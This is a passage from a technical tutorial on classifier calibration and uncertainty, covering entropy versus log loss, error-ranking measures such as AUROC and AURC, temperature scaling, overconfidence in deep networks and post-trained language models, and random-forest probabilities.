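Suppose a two-class classifier gives every label a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% of the labels are right. The entropy of each prediction is 0.47 bits. A right label has a log loss of 0.15 bits and a wrong one 3.32, so the mean log loss is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 = 0.79 bits. The mean log loss is higher than the entropy because the classifier is overconfident. If 95% of the labels were right, the mean log loss would be 0.31 bits, which is lower than the entropy.

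The test is most sensitive to miscalibration in very confident predictions. If a classifier is overconfident by 10 percentage points, its mean log loss exceeds the entropy by 0.32 bits at a confidence of 0.9 but by only 0.06 bits at 0.6. In small samples, the two can also differ by chance. With 100 predictions at 0.9, the difference would typically be about 0.1 bits even for a calibrated classifier.

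Comparing mean log loss with mean entropy can reveal faults that don't show up in the error rate. The classifier in the earlier example gave scans probabilities of 0.6 for a cyst, 0.3 for a nodule and 0.1 for cancer, when the true frequencies were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its error rate is 40%, which matches its confidence of 0.6. But its mean log loss is 1.61 bits, while its entropy is only 1.30 bits, because cancer is more common than it predicted.

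A classifier's mean log loss can equal its mean entropy even if it isn't calibrated, because overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others. If half the predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.8 and are right 96% of the time, the two means differ by less than 0.01 bits. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives a stricter version that compares log loss with entropy separately for each value of the entropy, which would reveal both faults in this example. It can still miss some errors in how probability is divided among the classes.

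Cao and colleagues applied the simpler test to language models, which write a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece. They compared the models' entropy on text that the models wrote with their log loss on text by people. Before training to follow instructions, models with up to about 70 billion weights had too much entropy, and the gap grew with the length of the text. One cause is that each model continues from its own output, so small mistakes accumulate. For encyclopaedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training to follow instructions generally lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

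### Ranking errors above correct predictions

Tests of the order use only the ranking of predictions by entropy, not the entropy values. Suppose a two-class classifier makes ten predictions, listed from lowest to highest entropy. The last column gives the error rate if the classifier answers the case in that row and all those above it, and a person handles the rest.

| Position | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Label | Error rate so far |
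|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.19 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | Wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.47 | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.97 | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.99 | Wrong | 30% |

One approach uses high entropy to flag likely errors. A cut-off of 0.85 bits flags the last three predictions, which include two of the three errors and one of the seven correct predictions. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a ranking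 no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

Matching each of the three errors with each of the seven correct predictions gives 21 pairs. The error in position 4 has higher entropy than three of the correct predictions, the error in position 8 than six, and the error in position 10 than all seven. The error therefore has higher entropy in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. With so few cases this is weak evidence, because a random order would do at least as well 13% of the time.

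An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as users set aside the most uncertain predictions. Accuracy is 70% on all ten predictions and 86% after setting aside the three with the highest entropy. It then falls to 75% with six set aside, because the confident error in position 4 remains while correct predictions are removed. Accuracy reaches 100% only when seven are set aside.

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases that the classifier still answers (the coverage). The area under it, the AURC, is the average of the last column, 0.153, and lower is better. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains, rejecting cases at random gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, here 0.30. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last and give an AURC of 0.065. *UtilityBench* (2026) subtracts this best value to get the excess AURC, here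 0.088.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows that the AURC can also be written as a sum over errors, each weighted by its position. The most confident error, in position 4, contributes 0.110, or 72% of the total. The errors in positions 8 and 10 contribute 0.034 and 0.010.

The AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a more accurate classifier can get a better AURC without ranking its errors any better. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show how many errors remain at a given workload.

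Neither measure reflects how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors in the same positions have the same AURC, however serious those errors are. For example, the AURC is the same whether the error in position 4 is a missed cancer or a false alarm.

An average over the whole curve can also favour the wrong method for a particular user. *Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that a method can have a good area under the curve because it does best at 50% to 70% coverage, but still do worse than other methods at 80%. A clinic that can review a fifth of its scans should therefore compare error rates at 80% coverage.

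### Passing one test and failing the other

A classifier's mean entropy can match its mean log loss even if its entropy doesn't rank errors above correct predictions. Suppose the ten labels stay the same but every confidence becomes 0.70, the overall accuracy. Mean entropy and mean log loss are then both 0.88 bits and the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten predictions have the same entropy.

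Tripling the raw scores behind the ten predictions has the reverse effect. The mean entropy falls from 0.56 to 0.23 bits, while the mean log loss rises from 0.81 to 1.63 bits. The classifier is now badly overconfident, but the predictions stay in the same order, so the AUROC and AURC don't change.

Temperature scaling never changes how a two-class network's predictions rank by entropy. Entropy depends only on the size of the difference between the two raw scores, and a larger difference always means lower entropy. Temperature scaling divides every difference by the same positive number, which preserves their ranking. It can therefore correct the level of entropy, but it can't help a network that fails to give its errors higher entropy than its correct predictions.

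With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how photos rank by entropy. The cat-or-dog photo (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has 1.07 bits of entropy and the chicken photo (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has 1.37. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the raw scores, which changes the entropies to 1.00 and 0.87 bits and reverses their order.

Using more than one temperature can also change the order of the predictions, even with two classes. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and fits a separate temperature for each. According to the paper, the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs, because pooling mixes confidences from different scales.

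The number of predictions that a fixed cut-off sets aside also depends on the overall level of entropy. A rule that sets aside every prediction above 0.5 bits would remove five of the ten in the table, but only two after the raw scores are tripled. Comparing two models at the same cut-off is therefore misleading unless the comparison also reports how many cases each model sets aside.

Even a classifier whose probabilities are all exactly right usually has an AUROC well below 1. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes half its predictions with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6. A fifth of its errors then fall in the confident half, and its AUROC is 0.70. A modest AUROC can mean that the outcomes are hard to predict, so some overlap between the entropies of right and wrong predictions is not a sign of a fault.

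### What studies have measured

*Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (Datta, Sakib and Paul, 2026) measured this overlap for a network that sorts locations into 29 classes of vegetation and other land cover. The paper used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the results of repeated passes through one network, here 50, with random parts switched off on each pass. Mean entropy was 2.59 bits for the 146 wrong predictions and 2.18 bits for the 224 correct ones (1.79 and 1.51 in the paper's natural-log units). The maximum for 29 classes is 4.86 bits.

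The difference between the means was 0.72 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The p-value of the rank test corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, so a randomly chosen correct prediction would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about three times in ten. Entropy could help a botanist decide which locations to visit first, but it would miss many errors.

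The entropy was probably too high. It averaged 2.34 bits over all 370 predictions, while the same network without dropout had a mean log loss of 1.65 bits. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the network.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found a much stronger signal in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On 861 questions about images from a hospital that was not in its training data, the model was 91.4% accurate, and its entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.86. Setting aside the fifth of answers with the highest entropy reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. This would send roughly 51 of the 74 errors to a person for review, along with about 120 correct answers.

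Entropy also helped predict which answers would change when the question was reworded, with an AUROC of 0.82. This is plausible because a two-class prediction with high entropy has a small margin. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 11.1% to 3.6% without changing the ranking, which it never does with two classes.

Their other results show that the tests can conflict on real data. On the new hospital's images, an ensemble of five versions of the model had an ECE of 7.8%, lower than the single model's, but its AUROC was only 0.75. It was also much less accurate, at 72.6%, partly because some of its members did very badly on these images.

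A version with adjustments to all 34 layers of its language component did even worse. Its AURC was 0.362 and its error rate 0.338, so it ranked its answers slightly worse than a random order would have.

On 196 questions about images from the original source, the unadapted model was more accurate than the single adapted one (84.7% against 80.6%), but its AURC was worse (0.113 against 0.060). The adapted model gave high confidence to far fewer of its mistakes, so it would be the better choice for a clinic that can review doubtful answers. These differences are uncertain because there were so few questions.

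Cattelan and Silva compared uncertainty measures by keeping each model's predicted labels fixed and changing only the measure used to rank them. They did this because a single network and an ensemble make different mistakes, so comparing the two doesn't show which measure is best. They tested confidence, entropy, mutual information and two kinds of variance between members, using ensembles of four networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

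For the ensembles, all the measures performed similarly on CIFAR-10, while confidence in the averaged prediction did best on CIFAR-100. With dropout, confidence did as well as the measures of disagreement or better. Cattelan and Silva conclude that ensembles are often better at setting aside errors mainly because their averaged predictions are better, and that measuring disagreement adds little for this purpose.

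Mutual information should do worse at this task because it measures only the disagreement between ensemble members. If the averaged prediction is calibrated, the chance of error is 1 minus its confidence, whether the doubt comes from noise in the data or from disagreement. For example, a calibrated ensemble whose members all give (0.5, 0.5) has zero mutual information, but half its predicted labels will be wrong.

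The choice of disagreement measure seems to matter less. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted probability ranked samples almost identically. Their Kendall rank correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 across three kinds of model, which means they put about 92% to 99% of pairs of samples in the same order.

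## Why deep networks became overconfident, and where they stand now

The size of a network's raw scores sets the level of its entropy. Ordinary training tends to make those scores too large, mainly because the log loss can keep falling long after the network labels every training example correctly.

### Lower loss without better labels

The chicken photo had scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which gave chicken a probability of 0.69. The label is right, but the loss is still 0.54 bits. Scaling up the scores reduces this loss without making the network any better at recognizing chickens. Doubling all three scores raises the probability to 0.90 and cuts the loss to 0.15 bits. Multiplying them by five gives a probability of 0.997 and a loss of 0.004 bits.

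Every training step pushes up the correct class's score. This push weakens as the class's probability approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so raising the score further always lowers the loss.

Larger scores also increase the loss from each mistake, so they reduce the total training loss only if the network gets nearly all its training examples right. A big enough network can do that by memorising them, but it then makes mistakes on new images with the same enlarged scores. The table shows a simplified two-class network that labels all its training images and 80% of its test images correctly, with the same gap between the two scores for every image.

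| Gap between scores | Confidence | Training loss (bits) | Test loss (bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 80% |
| 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 5.55 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 1.61 | 80% |

The first row is calibrated and has the lowest possible test loss for this network. But the training loss is lower in the other rows, and training minimizes only the training loss.

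In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in a 110-layer network trained to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both test error and test loss dropped. The test loss then rose again while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Stopping early would have given better probabilities but less accurate labels. People who choose networks by accuracy will therefore tend to choose overconfident ones.

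### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Memorisation by very large models can't be the only explanation for overconfidence, though Lane notes that it is the usual one. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, is overconfident too. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability for one of two classes.

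Their setting is about as favourable as it could be, because the data follow a logistic model and the number of training examples, *n*, is much larger than the number of features, *d*. Even so, when both numbers are large, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so having ten times as many examples per feature reduces it to about a tenth.

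The cause is ordinary estimation error in the weights. Among inputs that receive a predicted probability *p*, the true frequency of the class is

$$E_Z\left[\sigma\left(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + bZ\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, and *Z* is random noise with a standard normal distribution. The number *a* is slightly below 1 because the fitted scores are a stretched version of the true ones. The number *b* reflects the part of the true score that the fitted weights miss. The noise averages zero, but it lowers the true frequency when *p* is above 0.5. This happens because σ flattens as it approaches 1, so a true score below its expected value lowers the probability more than a score equally far above it raises the probability.

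With *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.31, for example, about 87% of inputs with a predicted probability of 0.90 would belong to the class. The stretching causes most of the gap between the two figures.

In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size from 400 to 10,000. They also fitted a five-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using each one's 3,072 colour values as features, and it was overconfident too. When they replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, so that the model was correct by construction, the overconfidence got worse.

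The theorem covers only models with no penalty on large weights, and Bai and colleagues expect such a penalty to reduce the error in general. The theorem also doesn't establish how overconfident a deep network should be, since deep networks usually have far more weights than training examples. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, because Bai and colleagues constructed an alternative to σ that produces underconfidence, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

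### The networks of 2017

Deep networks' reputation for overconfidence comes largely from the paper by Guo and colleagues. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with newer, much deeper networks such as ResNets and DenseNets. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a Wide ResNet, one of the newer networks, had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of only 72%.

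The table gives a selection of their results, with the ECE calculated for the top label in 15 bins.

| Task | Network and number of layers | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 32 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
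| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Bird species (200 classes) | ResNet, 50 | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| News articles (20 topics) | Word-averaging network, 3 | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Reuters articles (8 topics) | Word-averaging network, 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The two tasks with an ECE below 0.01 were easy. The networks misclassified only 2% of the house numbers and 3% of the Reuters articles, which left little room for overconfidence.

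Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of a network at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE substantially while lowering its error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep training stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration. The ECE of the 110-layer ResNet kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well beyond the point of best accuracy, but by 2017 designers had mostly reduced weight decay or dropped it.

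These findings fit the mechanism above, since larger networks memorise more easily and weight decay holds down the scores. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

The paper also tested more elaborate corrections than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which recombines the scores of all the classes, has 10,100 adjustable numbers for CIFAR-100. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly identical. The scores were too large by a roughly constant factor, which temperature scaling could correct with a single number.

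### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and raises the entropy, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. Neither changes the predicted label. With *T* = 2, the confidence for the chicken photo falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, so the raw scores aren't needed.

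The usual method chooses the *T* that minimises the log loss on labelled examples that were not part of the training set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show why this is an easy problem. Write β for 1/*T* and *L* for the mean log loss. Then

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\text{mean log loss} - \text{mean entropy}\right)$$

The loss is a bowl-shaped function of β, with a single lowest point as long as the network gets at least one of these examples wrong. The slope there is zero, so the mean entropy equals the mean log loss. On the fitting data, a temperature-scaled network therefore always passes the comparison of entropy and log loss described earlier.

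The ten ranked predictions in the previous section can serve as a tiny example. Three of them were wrong.

| Temperature | Average confidence | Mean entropy (bits) | Mean log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

At a temperature of 1, the log loss is above the entropy, so the predictions are overconfident and *T* should rise. At 3, the log loss is below the entropy, so *T* is too high. The two are equal at about 1.67, where the loss is lowest. The average confidence there is 0.74, still a little above the accuracy of 0.70. A variant by Clarté and colleagues, which Mattei and Loureiro describe, matches average confidence to accuracy instead, which would give a temperature of about 2.2. With thousands of examples, the two methods usually give closer temperatures.

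Mattei and Loureiro suggest that overfitting probably explains why the log loss can both cause overconfidence and correct it. A network with millions of weights can memorise its training labels, but fitting a single number on fresh examples leaves little room for overfitting. They add that theoretical work on logistic regression has found that calibration doesn't simply get worse as models grow.

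The method can fail if the fitting set is too small, because the network may happen to classify every example in it correctly. The loss then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so fitting *T* pushes every confidence towards 1. Requiring *T* to be at least 1 prevents this, but it also rules out any correction for underconfidence.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same kind of multiplier to two-class forecasts to test whether they varied too much or too little.

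### Newer image networks

By 2021, the best image classifiers no longer followed the pattern found in 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 networks from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Two of the best, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, did not use convolution, the operation in ResNets that slides small filters across an image.

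Within each family, lower error still sometimes came with worse calibration. A larger Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Training a large ResNet for longer lowered its error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028, as expected from the mechanism. The amount of data used for pretraining (training on a large general collection before the task itself) made almost no difference to calibration. One ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million images.

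Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major influence on calibration, because neither size nor pretraining could account for the differences between families. They reached this conclusion by elimination, but the families also differed in other parts of their training. The measurements were also sensitive to the number of bins, which determined whether more accurate networks in one family of ResNets had a higher or lower ECE.

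The differences are also small in practice. In one comparison, a large ResNet's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than a small one's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. If users could refer doubtful images to a person at a fixed cost, the large network cost less to use at every referral rate up to 70%.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, alongside a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, all three newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated than the Vision Transformer. Nearly all of ConvNeXt's initial calibration error was therefore a matter of scale,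 as it was for the 2017 ResNets, although those were overconfident.

### A lower ECE on harder images

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks under distribution shift. They used ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the older networks' ECE rose, as in earlier studies, but the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the newer networks' ECE again fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

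Much of the fall in ECE comes from two errors cancelling. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If blur lowers its accuracy to 77%, the gap disappears even though the network hasn't adjusted its confidence. Hekler and colleagues give essentially this explanation, as Minderer and colleagues did in 2021 for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the one clearly underconfident family in their study. After temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, that family's ECE rose with image damage, like that of the other families.

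For the same reason, correcting the underconfidence can make calibration worse on damaged images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage. Even after temperature scaling, however, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, so cancellation doesn't seem to explain all of their robustness.

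The ranking changed again on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The datasets ranged from 780 ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The ultrasound result is weak evidence, since a few hundred images are too few to measure calibration reliably, but the agreement across four tasks is stronger evidence.

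When Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images, ECE rose along with error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The designs were the same as in the ImageNet tests, so they attribute the earlier robustness on ImageNet to training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. Temperature scaling helped much less on the other three medical tasks than on skin lesions. A hospital would have to measure a network's calibration on its own scans, because it can't infer this from the network's ImageNet results.

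### Label smoothing and mixed images

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they didn't test them separately. The best evidence concerns label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

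This removes the incentive for ever larger scores, because the loss on such a target is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.91, which corresponds to a score 4.5 above the rest. But the 0.91 comes from a setting that someone chose, not from how often the network is right. A network that has learned to give its predicted labels a probability of 0.91 is underconfident by 6 percentage points if 97% of those labels are correct on new images.

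Minderer and colleagues tested this by training the same network with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how badly the test images were damaged. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of damage. In their view, smoothing only shifts the confidence, as a temperature does, but without fitting the shift to data. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their study trained with label smoothing.

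Mixing images has a related effect. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and divides the label by area. A network trained on such blends rarely has a target of 1, so it learns to make less confident predictions. If it does the same on ordinary photographs, which are clearer than the blends, it will be underconfident on them. This could plausibly explain the newer networks' underconfidence, but it needs the kind of controlled test that label smoothing has had.

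Focal loss instead multiplies each example's usual loss by (1 − p) raised to a power, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With a power of 2, an example with p = 0.9 contributes only a hundredth of its usual loss, so raising the correct class's score further reduces the loss very little.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review these and many other training methods in *h-calibration*, and find conflicting reports on how well they work. They attribute the conflict to the lack of a direct link between the methods and calibration. Discouraging high confidence helps an overconfident network, but does not guarantee that its confidence will end up at the right level. Applying these methods to a network already in use also means retraining it, which is expensive.

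### Ensembles and dropout

Deep ensembles and dropout sampling both lower confidence by averaging several predictions. The networks in a deep ensemble tend to agree on easy images and disagree on the ones they get wrong, so averaging lowers confidence most on the images they get wrong. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes memorising harder. The whole network is normally active after training, but dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, keeps switching off random parts over repeated passes. It needs only one trained network, though 50 passes take 50 times as much computation as one.

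Bai and colleagues say that both kinds of averaging generally reduce overconfidence while keeping or improving accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment supports this for overconfident networks, although their ensemble still benefited from calibration after averaging.

The same remedy would probably worsen the calibration of a network like ConvNeXt. If its ECE on ImageNet comes entirely from underconfidence, its average confidence is about 77% and its accuracy 86%. Averaging several such networks can't raise that confidence and would normally raise the accuracy a little, so the gap would widen.

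Dropout sampling also has the weakness that the spread of its predictions depends on the share of the network it switches off. Designers usually choose that share for accuracy, so there is no reason to expect the resulting confidence to match the error rate. The vegetation network of Datta and colleagues may be an example, since its entropy under dropout was probably too high.

### Language models as classifiers

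A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token, so it is a classifier with a very large number of classes. To get its answer to a multiple-choice question with options A to D, we take the probabilities it gives those four letters as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. For example, 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025.

Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model. Post-training, also called instruction tuning, then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was much worse calibrated after post-training than before it.

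*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in six models with public weights, using questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. It also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the standard text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model.

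| Model and size in billions of weights | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
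| Gemma 3, 4 | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average it added 0.13 to the ECE, and the chat template added another 0.03. The tuned version of the smaller Gemma model has an ECE almost equal to its error rate, which is what a model would get if it were always certain.

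Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE and Brier scores cover all four options, but the values look as if they were computed from the chosen answer alone. The smaller Gemma model is right 58% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.42, but a score averaged over four options couldn't exceed about 0.36 at that accuracy. The test probably had only 285 questions, because 15 of the 18 reported accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance. Most of the base models have an ECE close to that, but the largest increases are far too big to be chance.

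The good calibration of base models is consistent with how training enlarges scores. Pretraining also uses the log loss, but on so much text that a model sees most of it only a few times and can't memorise it.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards correct answers, which favours putting all the probability on the most likely one. If A is the right answer to 60% of questions of some kind and B to the other 40%, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, while one that answers A and B in those proportions is right only 52% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two further explanations from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that the models used to score responses give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are right, and Xiao and colleagues found that training on people's preferences makes a model neglect alternative answers.

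Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found the same concentration of probability in a larger comparison of models from five developers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues warn that the ECE does not always detect this. Like the football program that gave every home team a 60% chance, such a model has a low ECE if its nearly constant confidence happens to match its accuracy.

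Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. Müller and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Two families, gpt-oss and Magistral, settled on one option early and were as polarised as ordinary tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their working, and their final probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the base models, or better. The poor results for Qwen3 in the table don't necessarily contradict this, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model answer at once. Müller and colleagues suspect that the difference between the families comes from the developers' training methods, which are mostly not public.

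Results for the same model family can also conflict. Mistral's models were an exception to the polarisation that Müller and colleagues found. But *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes the answer probabilities of the tuned Mistral and Llama 2 models as "anti-calibrated" on one set of questions. Most of the other models it tested were well calibrated by the same measure.

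Confidence can also be measured without token probabilities, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the responses agree. If eight of ten responses reach the same answer, the confidence is 0.8. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated by a measure of this kind, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each spoil this calibration. By contrast, Müller and colleagues tried four measures on long scientific answers from tuned and reasoning models, and found that only agreement between responses was well calibrated.

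The two studies used different questions and grouped the answers differently, so both may be right about their own cases. Part of Müller and colleagues' evidence is a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This is a weaker test of calibration, because the correlation would be perfect even if every confidence were 20 percentage points too high.

When tuned models are asked how sure they are of an answer, they are biased towards answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models gave the same answer a probability 16 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own response than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting it as the user's lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 without retraining.

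Temperature scaling works on language models too, and researchers have used it to repair calibration after post-training. The "temperature" setting in many chatbots is the same operation, but users adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied, so the temperature they choose may not make the probabilities match the error rate.

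## How random forests produce probabilities, and how those go wrong

A random forest produces probabilities by counting the training cases of each class in a tree's leaf, then averaging over trees. It has no raw scores for training to inflate, so the main cause of overconfidence in networks doesn't apply to it. The leaf counts tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, while averaging pulls them towards the middle. A forest can therefore be overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on another, depending on which effect is larger.

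### From resamples to an average

The algorithm trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is a random resample of the training data. If the data cover 1,000 patients, the sample leaves out any given patient with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%, so each tree trains on roughly 63% of the patients. At each split, the algorithm commonly tries the square root of the total number of features, such as 4 out of 16. The default forest in the software that Shaker and Hüllermeier used has 100 such trees, each split until its leaves are pure.

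Averaging the leaf shares and counting the trees' votes give the same probability for a new patient if every leaf is pure, but the results differ more as the leaves get larger. Suppose 60% of patients like this one have the disease, and each leaf holds 20 of them. The leaf shares average about 60%, which is right. But ill patients outnumber healthy ones in about 81% of such leaves (counting a tie as half), so about 81% of the trees would vote for the disease. With 100 patients per leaf, about 98% would. The share of votes rises because larger leaves more reliably show that the disease is the more common class, even though the patient's risk is still 60%.

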